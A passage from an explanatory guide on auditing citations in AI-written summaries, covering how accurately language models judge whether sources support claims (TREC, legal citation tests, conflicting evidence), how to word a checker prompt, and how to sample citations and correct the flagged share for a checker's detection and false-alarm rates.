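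The same study shows why such measurements are uncommon. The researchers calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed cases to get a usefully precise estimate of the share caught. If 10% of transcripts have the flaw, finding 100 cases means reading about 1,000 transcripts. The researchers struggled to find that many cases even after sampling flagged runs more heavily. A smaller sample of unflagged transcripts is still worth reading, and Dubois and colleagues recommend it for any tool that reports only the cases it finds. In the airline audit, reading 40 uncited transcripts was enough to rule out most meanings of "often".

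### Themes that overstate rare, dramatic cases

Summaries of interviews often present themes instead of percentages. In thematic analysis, researchers label meaningful passages with short descriptions, called codes, then group related codes into themes. Readers will usually take a theme such as "parents struggled with the cost of care" to describe a common experience, even though it contains no word like "often".

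*LLM-TA* (Raza, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to produce themes from nine focus groups with 42 parents of children with a rare heart condition. A researcher who had analyzed the same transcripts by hand reviewed the results and found that some themes gave too much weight to rare, dramatic experiences. One theme, finding relief in a diagnosis after a health crisis, drew heavily on cases of cardiac arrest, but most parents whose children had been diagnosed by chance reported more anxiety, not relief. Another was the financial challenge of care, which parents had rarely mentioned.

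Passages about cardiac arrest and money existed, so a check of the quotations could have passed. The passages supported the claim that some parents had these experiences, but not that the experiences were typical. The expert also found plain misreadings. One of the model's themes was that parents wanted simplicity when discussing the condition. The parents actually wanted a comprehensive understanding of it, so quotations from them would contradict the theme.

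The number of codes behind a theme doesn't show how common it is either. GPT-4o mini produced about one code for every 225 words, or about 50 for the median session transcript of 11,457 words, so twelve codes could easily come from one talkative parent. An auditor should therefore count parents, and also report how many sessions they came from, because one parent's story can prompt others in the room to tell similar ones. For example, the auditor could report "six of 42 parents, in two of nine groups".

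Automatic scores didn't reveal the problem. The simplest version of the system matched 75–100% of the human themes, depending on the measure, but those scores compare the themes' wording and ideas, not how many parents share them. The evidence on overstatement comes from one expert, who had helped write the human themes, and from a small, old model. A newer model would probably misread fewer passages, but it would still have to count parents to identify typical experiences.

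That count is only possible if the summary links each theme back to the interviews. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, built a system that does this. A language model writes the codes and themes, while an ordinary program records which interview passage each code came from and which theme it belongs to. An auditor can then list the passages behind a theme and count the interviews that contain a clear example.

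In a test on Danish interviews about family life, the model produced fewer and broader themes than human researchers. Broad themes can inflate the count of supporting examples. Nearly every interview might fit "family roles changed", while only a few might describe a mother returning to work against her husband's wishes. If the summary makes the narrower claim, the auditor has to judge the passages against that claim, not the theme's title.

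## How accurately language models judge support

Auditors often use a language model to check citations because it can check far more than a person has time for. Researchers test the model's accuracy in two main ways. Some compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same claim–source pairs. This method can use errors that real systems make, but the human verdicts may be wrong. Others plant errors in real citations and count how many the model catches. The right answers are then mostly known, but the planted errors may differ from those in real summaries.

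### GPT-4o and human judges at TREC

A large early comparison of human and GPT-4o grades comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly search-system competition run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2024, the competing systems answered questions and cited passages from the web. Thakur and colleagues had NIST's human judges and GPT-4o grade how well the first passage cited for each sentence supported it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its scores are mostly of historical interest.

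On 22 topics, the human judges worked from scratch, without seeing the model's labels. Both graded the same 6,742 pairs:

| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 (41%) | 3,110 (46%) |
| Partial support | 1,652 (25%) | 2,421 (36%) |
| No support | 2,338 (35%) | 1,211 (18%) |

The two judges chose the same label for 56% of the pairs. Picking labels at random in the same proportions would have produced about 34% agreement, so they agreed more often than chance would predict, but not closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.33.

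GPT-4o chose "no support" about half as often as the human judges did. In the most common disagreement, which occurred in 15% of all pairs, the human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". This disagreement doesn't affect an audit that only separates full support from anything less. On that distinction, GPT-4o and the human judges agreed on about 74% of the pairs.

On another 14 topics, with 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. Seeing the label probably explains some of the increase, but these topics may also have been easier. Higher agreement doesn't mean higher accuracy, because judges can adopt a label that is wrong.

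### Why the recheck doesn't measure accuracy

Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to judge 537 of the pairs on which the human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. For the topics judged from scratch, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs, with the original human judge on 31%, and with neither on 18%. For the other topics, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o on 52% and with the original human judge on 37%.

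The paper treats this as evidence that a model can replace human judges. But the recheck included only disagreements, so it can't show how often the model or the human judges were right overall. Both may have made the same mistake on some of the 56% of pairs on which they agreed.

If the rechecked pairs are typical of all the from-scratch disagreements between GPT-4o and the original judge, which make up 44% of the pairs, the independent judge would side with GPT-4o on about 22% of all pairs and with the original judge on about 14%. If the independent judge also confirmed every label on which the two had agreed, GPT-4o would match the independent judge on 78% of all pairs and the original judge would on 70%. If the independent judge confirmed only 80% of those labels, the figures would be 67% and 58%. The recheck is therefore some evidence that GPT-4o's rate of agreement with this one person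 was about nine percentage points higher than the original judge's, but it doesn't show how accurate GPT-4o was.

In the same sample, GPT-4o looks lenient compared with the original judges but strict compared with the independent judge. The original judges chose "no support" for 47% of the rechecked pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half, and the independent judge chose "full support" for half.

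Thakur and colleagues also examined individual errors by GPT-4o and human judges. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes rated a sentence as fully supported because it overlooked the end of the sentence, or as partially supported when the passage only shared the sentence's theme. Human judges missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. In one case, the passage and the answer both gave a couple's ages as 19 and 19, but the human judge chose "no support". Human judges also sometimes chose "full support" when the passage contained none, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere.

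A second model is a poor way to settle such disagreements. Llama 3.1 405B, given the same instructions as GPT-4o, agreed with it much more than with the human judges. For the pairs judged from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the human judges. Two models can share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a careful person.

### Ranking systems is easier than judging one citation

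GPT-4o ranked the competing systems much as the human judges did, even though it often disagreed with them on individual citations. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was above 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. Each system's score is an average over many citations, which partly cancels out the errors on individual ones. A checker that overstates every system's score by about the same amount can also rank the systems correctly.

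*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared NIST's judges with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on answers to longer questions. The model again ranked the systems much as the people did, but its scores for answers to individual questions varied more. The paper calls it a reliable substitute for human judges when ranking systems. But someone auditing a single summary needs the individual verdicts to be right, and a good ranking doesn't show that they are.

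### Why agreement varies between studies

Later studies report agreement from slightly better than chance to nearly perfect:

| Study | What the model judged | Exact agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GANDR* | Claims in legal answers, with four labels | 46% | 0.28 |
| Thakur and colleagues | Sentences and web passages, with three labels | 56% | about 0.33 |
| Li and colleagues | Existence, fidelity and applicability of Chinese legal citations | not given here | 0.82 |
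| Zhang and colleagues | Clinical claims and short quotations, with three labels | 89–91% | 0.81–0.86 |

These figures don't show that models judge medicine better than law. Zhang and colleagues' judge had to read only a claim and its quotations, and part of that task may have been easier. The two people who checked its work agreed with each other on 91% of the pairs, about as often as they agreed with the model. The legal auditor in *GANDR* often agreed with two law-trained annotators that a claim lacked enough support, but chose a different label for the problem. Its least reliable label was "miscited", which was correct for only 15 of 35 claims. Such a model could find weak citations, but a person would need to sort them by type of problem.

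Accuracy scores also depend on where the reference labels come from. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight models on 624 claim–source pairs from deep research, using reference labels produced by a group of six models. A high score therefore shows agreement with other models, which may all have missed the same error. The six models disagreed in 115 decisions about factual support and 263 about relevance. Many of the relevance disputes arose because the instructions didn't clearly separate relevance from factual support, so the models disagreed about sources that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim's facts.

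### The right case but the wrong page

Planted errors avoid some of these problems. Verma took citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and made three kinds of change:

- **A different case:** a citation from an unrelated document replaces the original.
- **A related case:** another case cited in the same document replaces the original. Verma could do this only for court opinions.
- **A different page:** the case stays the same, but the page number changes.

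Verma tested 14 configurations of 13 models. Each model received a paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page. It then answered whether the citation supported the legal point and gave a reason. Verma measured the detection rate, which is the share of altered citations that a model flagged, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of original citations that it wrongly flagged.

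The models caught 93–100% of citations to a different case and 74–93% of those to a related case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The table shows the wrong-page results for seven of the configurations, with detection first and false alarms second.

| Model | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% / 35% | 80% / 51% |
| GPT-5 | 56% / 12% | 77% / 14% |
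| GPT-5.4 | 49% / 16% | 64% / 15% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 60% / 13% | 82% / 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% / 8% | 65% / 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% / 4% | 54% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% / 11% | 83% / 12% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged about a third of the original citations. Claude Opus 4.6 raised very few false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of the wrong pages. The two rates need to be read together, because a checker that flags every citation has a detection rate of 100%. Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering, improved both rates for GPT-5.4, raising detection in both collections and slightly reducing false alarms.

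Verma examined the citations to wrong pages that GPT-5 had accepted. In one example, a court opinion quotes "statements must be analyzed in context" from an earlier decision. The quotation is on page 364, but the altered citation gives page 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" something similar, although page 371 contains no such words.

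For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly stated something it didn't contain. This covers only GPT-5's misses, so the proportion may differ for other models. In 92% of the misses where the paragraph included a word-for-word quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A simple text search would have exposed nearly all of those.

The test isolates the problem of telling support from a shared topic, since the wrong page usually has the same names, dispute and vocabulary as the right one. But the low detection rates don't mean that models miss half of all bad citations in AI-written summaries, because the legal point was usually on another page of the cited decision, and many summaries cite whole documents without page numbers.

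The test's expected answers are also imperfect. Three legal analysts labeled a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and their labels matched the expected ones 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some altered pages may have supported the claim by chance, which would make a model's detection rate look too low. Some of the original citations may have been wrong, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be citation errors that the model flagged correctly. The results for briefs are less precise because only 145 of their citations gave a page.

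### Stricter instructions catch more errors and raise more false alarms

Verma then rewrote the instructions to target the mistakes that GPT-5 had made. This page-grounded prompt required a model to:

1. look for any quoted words on the cited page, and reject the citation if they were missing;
2. judge the page itself, not what the case is generally about;
3. accept the citation only if the page supported the specific claim, not just the same area of law.

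It also included an instruction for the model not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless the page contained that statement or a close paraphrase. A new example showed a page that came from the right case but didn't support the claim.

Every model caught more wrong pages, with detection rising by 10–28 percentage points in court opinions and 7–36 points in briefs. The quotation check explains only part of the increase, because GPT-5's detection in court opinions rose by 10.5 points even when the paragraph contained no quotation. But false alarms also rose for every model, by 1–25 points.

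Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the model and on how many citations are bad. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 citations, of which 100 give the wrong page and 900 are sound. Using the rates for court opinions, the two prompts would give these results:

| Model | Errors caught, before → after | False alarms, before → after | Extra false alarms per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 → 52 | 37 → 46 | 0.6 |
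| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 68 | 99 → 123 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 56 → 69 | 104 → 152 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 60 → 73 | 118 → 176 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 → 78 | 107 → 328 | 11.8 |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models more skeptical overall but not more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 19 more errors but also flagged 221 more sound citations. It seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 more errors with only nine more false alarms. The stricter prompt would clearly be worth using with Opus, although the model would still miss about half of the wrong pages.

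### Missing support is harder to detect than a contradiction

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, giving them the full decision with each claim. The decision supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half, and didn't mention the subject of the remaining quarter. Separating the last two groups can show whether models have more trouble with contradictions or with sources that don't address the claim, which a yes-or-no test can't show.

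The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 97% of the claims correctly, and five of the other six reached at least 90%. On average, the seven models labeled 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. Much of the second figure comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 49% of the unaddressed claims. Without it, the average is about 10%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted claims.

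Among claims that the decision didn't address, the hardest to label were those that named a relevant precedent the decision didn't mention. On average, the models labeled 72% of these correctly, compared with 97% of claims that contradicted the decision by altering one of its conditions. Unlike an altered condition, a missing precedent doesn't conflict with any particular sentence in the decision.

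These scores are much higher than Verma's, partly because the errors are easier to spot. A language model wrote the test claims by following a fixed list of distortions, and the researchers appear to have used Gemini 3 Flash itself. Claims written in a model's own style may be easier for that model to judge. The models were also given the whole decision to read rather than a single page.

Whether some recorded errors really are errors depends on how much background knowledge a checker may use. One claim described an appeal about leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured, but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law that makes this a crime. Many models marked the claim as supported, which Demir and Canbaz count as an error because the description isn't in the text. A lawyer might accept the claim, since the law's number identifies the offense.

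### When a model is stricter than human annotators

Models can also reject claims that people would accept. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) traced the errors of a fact-checking program built on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, using 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two versions of FEVER, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia. In one part of the study, the program searched only small sets of evidence that human annotators had selected.

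The program answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of these, the model had received all the annotated evidence. The model itself chose "not enough information" for 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it gave a firm verdict, but the program's rules changed it to "not enough information".

The researchers suggest that in the 15 cases the model applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators. For example, it didn't accept that a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film refuted the claim that it was a horror film. In other cases, it didn't divide two given numbers to check a percentage. The standard is arguably right for the film, since a film can be both, but too strict for the percentage. These explanations are tentative because another language model, Claude, proposed them after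 seeing the cases.

The 18 replaced verdicts had a different cause. The program required extra evidence for claims that reported someone's words, and it mistook "35% of revenue goes to states" for such a claim because "states" can be a verb. In five other cases, the model concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Taking the verdict from the model's ratings of the passages would have given the right answer in all five.

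The main direction of error reversed when the researchers let the same model search all of Wikipedia. The annotators had marked 65 of the Wikipedia claims as lacking enough evidence. The model labeled 49 of these correctly with the small sets, but only 14 with the full encyclopedia. Nearly all of the 51 errors were firm verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The small sets contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims, so the model had little to mistake for evidence. Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and the model drew conclusions from them. Some of these conclusions may have been right if the annotators had overlooked a useful page, but the drop is so large that such oversights probably don't explain most of it.

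### Mixed evidence and the labels that models avoid

Sources sometimes contain evidence both for and against a claim. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested how often models choose one side in such cases even when they can answer "conflicting". One example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models returned "refuted" with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

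Xu also tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on AVeriTeC claims. The models received the evidence in their input, so a failed search can't explain their errors. The table shows how often each model answered "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label was "conflicting" or "not enough evidence".

| Model | Conflicting evidence (150 claims) | Not enough evidence (35 claims) |
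|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% |

These rates came from instructions that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict, with four conditions for using it and three worked examples. With neutral instructions that only named the four labels, the models chose a side in 59–64% of the conflicting cases. The detailed instructions therefore prevented many errors, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they also made models report conflicts that weren't there. Another weakness is that nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

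The models often identified conflicting evidence when asked about it separately. In a new session, Xu asked whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting cases where it had first chosen only one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and their first verdict had been right, they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively.

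When asked to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict, GPT-5.6 Terra made 27 errors on the conflicting cases instead of 44, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 33 instead of 45, but Mistral Small 4 made 37 instead of 32. In most of their remaining errors, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had listed evidence against the side they chose. Anyone using this method should therefore read the list as well as the verdict.

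Stated confidence was little help in finding these errors, averaging 0.90 when the panel wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when its firm verdict was right. Majority voting also hid some conflicts. In 13 of 27 panel errors, one model had not chosen a side, but the other two outvoted it. Reporting a conflict whenever any model detected one cut the panel's errors on conflicting cases from 19% to 10%, but also lowered its accuracy on one-sided cases from 78% to 67%.

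Stronger models released since these tests may make fewer such errors, but an auditor can't assume they do because they are stronger overall. In Verma's test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

### What decides the direction of error

These results are compatible because the same model can be too lenient with some texts and too strict with others. Qwen 3.5 9B made both kinds of error with the same instructions, depending on the text. A model is more likely to wrongly answer "supported" when the text is related to the claim but doesn't settle it, and to wrongly answer "silent" when the text settles the claim only through an inference.

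The instructions given to a model determine how much evidence it treats as enough. Verma's stricter prompt made every model more likely to reject claims, and Xu's detailed definitions made models less likely to give firm verdicts. The tie-breaking rule that Zhang and colleagues gave their judge may also explain why the judge was stricter than the human annotators. Annotators apply their own standard when they write the reference labels, so a model can seem too strict simply because the annotators allowed more inference.

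Models still differ when given the same instructions and evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence and looked at 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. Depending on the model, 17 to 82 of these claims ended as "not enough information", partly because of the program's rules. Model size didn't predict this number, since the smallest of three Qwen models had the fewest such claims.

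To learn whether a checker is too strict or too lenient, an auditor needs to test it on both supported and unsupported claims, with sources that are all on the right topic. A test with only supported claims can show that the checker rejects too many, but not that it accepts too many. A test with only unsupported claims has the opposite limitation.

### Instructing a checker

A useful prompt names the evidence that the model must find and the inferences it may make. An auditor could start with something like this:

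> Read the whole source. Copy the sentences that bear on the claim, including any that count against it. Compare each part of the claim with those sentences and list any part they don't cover. You may do arithmetic with numbers in the source and recognize paraphrases, but don't add facts from memory. If the source is on the topic but neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the verdict is "silent". Give your verdict last.

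The prompt also needs a definition and an example of each of the four verdicts. The example for "silent" should come from a source on the same topic as the claim, since models can usually reject an unrelated source without an example. If a citation gives a page number, the auditor should supply that page first, and the rest of the document only after the model has judged that page. The auditor can then tell a wrong page number from a claim that is missing from the whole source.

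A program should confirm that the copied sentences are in the source and compare the verdict with the model's notes. If the notes list a part of the claim that the source doesn't cover but the verdict is "full support", the pair should go back for another reading. Automatically changing the verdict to "silent" would repeat the mistake in Pavlíček and colleagues' program.

Running the check twice can reveal unstable verdicts. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 requests without changing them, the model changed its verdict on 20, although its overall accuracy barely changed. A person can then judge the claim-source pairs whose verdicts changed, without seeing the model's verdicts.

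Before using the prompt on a whole summary, the auditor should try it on pairs that a person has already judged. Sound citations from similar summaries can provide the supported pairs. The auditor can make unsupported pairs by matching the same claims with other passages from the same sources and having a person confirm that those passages don't contain the claim. Fifty of each is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If the model catches 35 of 50 unsupported pairs, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%.

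The auditor can then compare prompts by their detection and false alarm rates, and will also need these rates later to correct the audit's overall result. Ten more false alarms may be acceptable to catch one more error in a medical summary that doctors will use, but in a quick review of a long reading list, the same prompt might make the reviewer spend most of their time checking false alarms.

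## Checking a large number of citations: sampling, correction and cost

An auditor with hundreds of verdicts usually wants to report a rate, and most studies use two. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany, so useless extra citations lower it. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, with uncited claims counted as unsupported.

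At TREC, Thakur and colleagues give a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. In their example of a three-sentence answer, one citation partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation. The citations earn 1.5 points in total. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5.

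The rates depend on how partial support is weighted. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines precision and recall without half points. A sentence counts toward recall only if its citations together fully support it. A citation that partially supports a sentence counts toward precision only if the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. Under these rules, the TREC example would score 0.5 for precision and 0.33 for recall. But if a sentence names two health benefits of cycling and cites one source for each, both citations count in full, whereas TREC's weights would give each of them half a point.

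The method of averaging also changes the result. Suppose one report has 100 citations, 90 of them sound, and another has 10, 2 of them sound. Pooling the citations gives 92 of 110, or 84%, while averaging the two reports' rates gives 55%. The pooled figure describes the citations as a whole, and the average gives each report equal weight. An audit should state which one it uses.

### Judging only the first citation

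A report with 60 claims and two sources for each has 120 claim–source pairs. At six minutes a pair, one person needs 12 hours to read them all.

TREC faced this problem on a larger scale because it let systems cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. Thakur and colleagues had the resources to judge either every citation on a few topics or one citation per sentence on many topics. They chose to cover more topics and judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. Upadhyay and colleagues did the same in 2025.

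The rule counts only the first citation in each sentence. A sentence with one supporting citation followed by two useless ones therefore gets a full score, although its true precision is one in three. If the first source doesn't address the claim, the sentence scores zero even when the second fully supports it. The rule also gives no credit when two sources support a sentence only in combination.

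Giving each sentence only one verdict also changes what precision and recall measure. Precision can no longer penalize overcitation, as it was meant to. If every sentence has a citation, precision and recall are identical because both are calculated from the same verdicts. They differ only if some sentences have no citation. One system in the 2024 results had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, a ratio of 0.64, which means that roughly 64% of its sentences had a citation.

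An auditor with a similar budget could check a random citation from each sentence instead of the first one. To estimate precision, the auditor would weight each verdict by the number of citations in its sentence, since a citation that shares a sentence with nine others had a one-in-ten chance of selection. To measure recall, the auditor would still have to read every citation in a sentence, so this would need a separate, smaller sample of sentences.

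### How many pairs to read

An auditor who only needs the failure rate can check a random sample of claim-source pairs instead of all of them. If 12 of 100 randomly chosen pairs fail, the best estimate is that 12% of all pairs fail. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, is about 7% to 20%. This is enough to rule out a failure rate of 2% or 40%, but not to tell 8% from 18%.

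Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many pairs. With 48 failures in 400 pairs, the interval is about 9% to 16%. The total number of citations hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of that total, so an auditor who checks 100 pairs learns almost as much about a million citations as about 5,000.

If 5% of the claim-citation pairs in a large collection were unsupported, a sample of 60 would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so a sample of 60 with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs read gives a quick estimate of this limit.

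The limit is tighter when the sample includes a large share of the pairs. If an auditor reads 60 of the 120 pairs in a single report and finds no failures, the other 60 probably contain at most four.

All of this assumes that the claim-source pairs are chosen at random. The first 100 citations in a report are not a suitable sample, because introductions and conclusions cite sources for different kinds of claims. The auditor should number the pairs and use a program to pick from them at random. Pairs whose sources can't be read should stay in the sample, since replacing them with pairs that are easier to check would bias it toward free web pages.

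### Citations from the same report are alike

An auditor who wants to know how well a system cites in general will sample citations from many of its reports. Citations in one report tend to be accurate or inaccurate together, because they share a topic, a set of search results and sometimes a single misread source. Ten citations from one report therefore give less information about the system than ten from different reports.

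Survey statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, which is 0 if citations in the same report are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always share the same verdict. The sample is then worth a smaller number of independent pairs:

effective number = pairs read / (1 + (pairs per report − 1) × correlation)

With 10 pairs from each of 10 reports and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 pairs give about as much information as 36 independent pairs. If 12 of the 100 failed, the interval would be about 5% to 26% instead of 7% to 20%.

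Spreading the sample across more reports takes little extra work and recovers most of the lost precision. At the same correlation, two pairs from each of 50 reports give as much information as about 83 independent pairs, and one pair from each of 100 reports gives as much as 100. The main reason to take more pairs from each report is that every new report requires some initial work, such as learning a technical subject.

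This adjustment isn't needed when the audit concerns only one report and the pairs are a random sample from it. The result then applies to that report, even if the report is unusual.

### When to sample by importance

A random sample can estimate how often sources support the claims in a summary, but a reader deciding whether to act on the summary needs to know whether the specific claims behind that decision are supported. If a medical summary has 120 claim-source pairs and only one supports the recommended dose, a random sample of 40 has a two-in-three chance of leaving that pair out, so the reader should check it whether or not it is in the sample.

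To check the most important citations and also estimate the overall failure rate, the auditor can divide the list before opening any source. The auditor then reads every citation behind the main conclusions or behind a figure that someone might act on, and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 20 of the 120 pairs are central and 3 of them fail. The auditor reads 40 of the other 100 and finds 2 failures, which suggests about 5 among the 100. The estimate for the report is therefore 8 failures in 120, or 6.7%. Combining the raw counts would give 5 in 60, or 8.3%, because the central pairs, which failed more often, make up a third of the pairs read but only a sixth of the report.

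The separate rates are worth reporting too. In this example, 15% of the central citations fail, which should worry a reader more than the overall rate.

### Correcting for the checker's errors

A language model can read all the pairs, but it misses some bad citations and flags some sound ones, so the share it flags isn't the share that is unsupported. If its detection rate and false alarm rate are known, simple algebra can correct that share.

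The flagged pairs come from two groups, unsupported citations that the model caught and sound citations that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and epidemiologists have used it since. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade text, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above.

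Suppose a model flags 20% of 1,000 pairs. Its detection rate is 59.8% and its false alarm rate is 13.1%, as Verma measured for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on wrong page numbers in court opinions. The true rate is then (0.200 − 0.131) / (0.598 − 0.131), or about 14.8%. The 1,000 pairs would divide roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 88 | 60 | 148 |
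| Sound | 112 | 740 | 852 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 88 of the 200 flags, or 44%, are right. Sound citations outnumber unsupported ones nearly six to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. If only 2% of the citations were unsupported, about 9% of the flags would be right.

With these error rates, the uncorrected share is too high when fewer than about 25% of pairs are unsupported, as in this example, and too low when more are. If half the pairs were unsupported, the model would flag only 36%. Uncorrected rates from a model like this therefore understate the difference between good and bad reports.

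**Uncertainty in the error rates.** The corrected rate looks more exact than it is, because the detection and false alarm rates are themselves estimates from a sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that includes all three sources of error. With *p* for the flagged share among *n* pairs, *t* for the true rate, *D* for the detection rate measured on *a* unsupported pairs, and *F* for the false alarm rate measured on *b* sound pairs, it becomes:

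variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t²·D(1 − D)/a + (1 − t)²·F(1 − F)/b] / (D − F)²

If the auditor measured the two error rates on 100 unsupported and 100 sound pairs, the estimate of 14.8% has a margin of error of about 13.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 28%. Running the model on a million pairs instead of 1,000 would barely narrow the margin, because about 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate. Labeling more sound pairs helps more. If the same 200 labels are split into 160 sound and 40 unsupported pairs, the margin falls to about 12 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten pairs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to split the rest.

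If the pairs come from many reports, the interval also has to allow for similarity between pairs from the same report. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of peer reviews, where GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers were similar. For each of 10,000 draws, the researchers sampled whole papers at random from their set of 82, allowing repeats, redrew the model's error rates, and recalculated the corrected result. They took the middle 95% of these results as the interval. An auditor can do the same by drawing whole reports instead of papers.

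**Human labels alone can give a more precise estimate.** In this example, using only human judgments of 200 randomly chosen pairs would have given a margin of error of about 5 points instead of 13.5. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming that the model can read an unlimited number of pairs. A model equally accurate on supported and unsupported citations would have to be right about 85% of the time if half the citations were unsupported, and about 91% if 15% were.

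None of the seven models tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, reached the required accuracy. On AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini reached it. So the correction isn't always a poor use of labels, but an auditor should do this calculation before relying on it.

### Why the correction can fail

The formula assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rates on the audited text as on the test set. The share of bad citations can differ between the two. Lee and colleagues show that a test set in which half the citations are unsupported can still give an unbiased correction for a summary with far fewer bad citations.

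The kinds of error do have to match, however, because a model catches some far more often than others. With the rates that Verma measured for GPT-5.4, a document in which it flags 20% of the pairs could have any of these true rates:

| Errors in the document | Detection rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong pages | 59.8% | 14.8% |
| Half wrong pages, half unrelated cases | 79.8% | 10.3% |
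| All related cases | 90.3% | 8.9% |
| All unrelated cases | 99.8% | 8.0% |

Nobody knows the mix before the audit, so the result could be wrong by a factor of nearly two even if every measured rate is exact.

A change in the false alarm rate affects the estimate even more. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the sound citations in the new document instead of 13.1%, the true rate is 20%, and if it wrongly flags 16%, the true rate is 9%. Shifts of this size are plausible. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, the eight models rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

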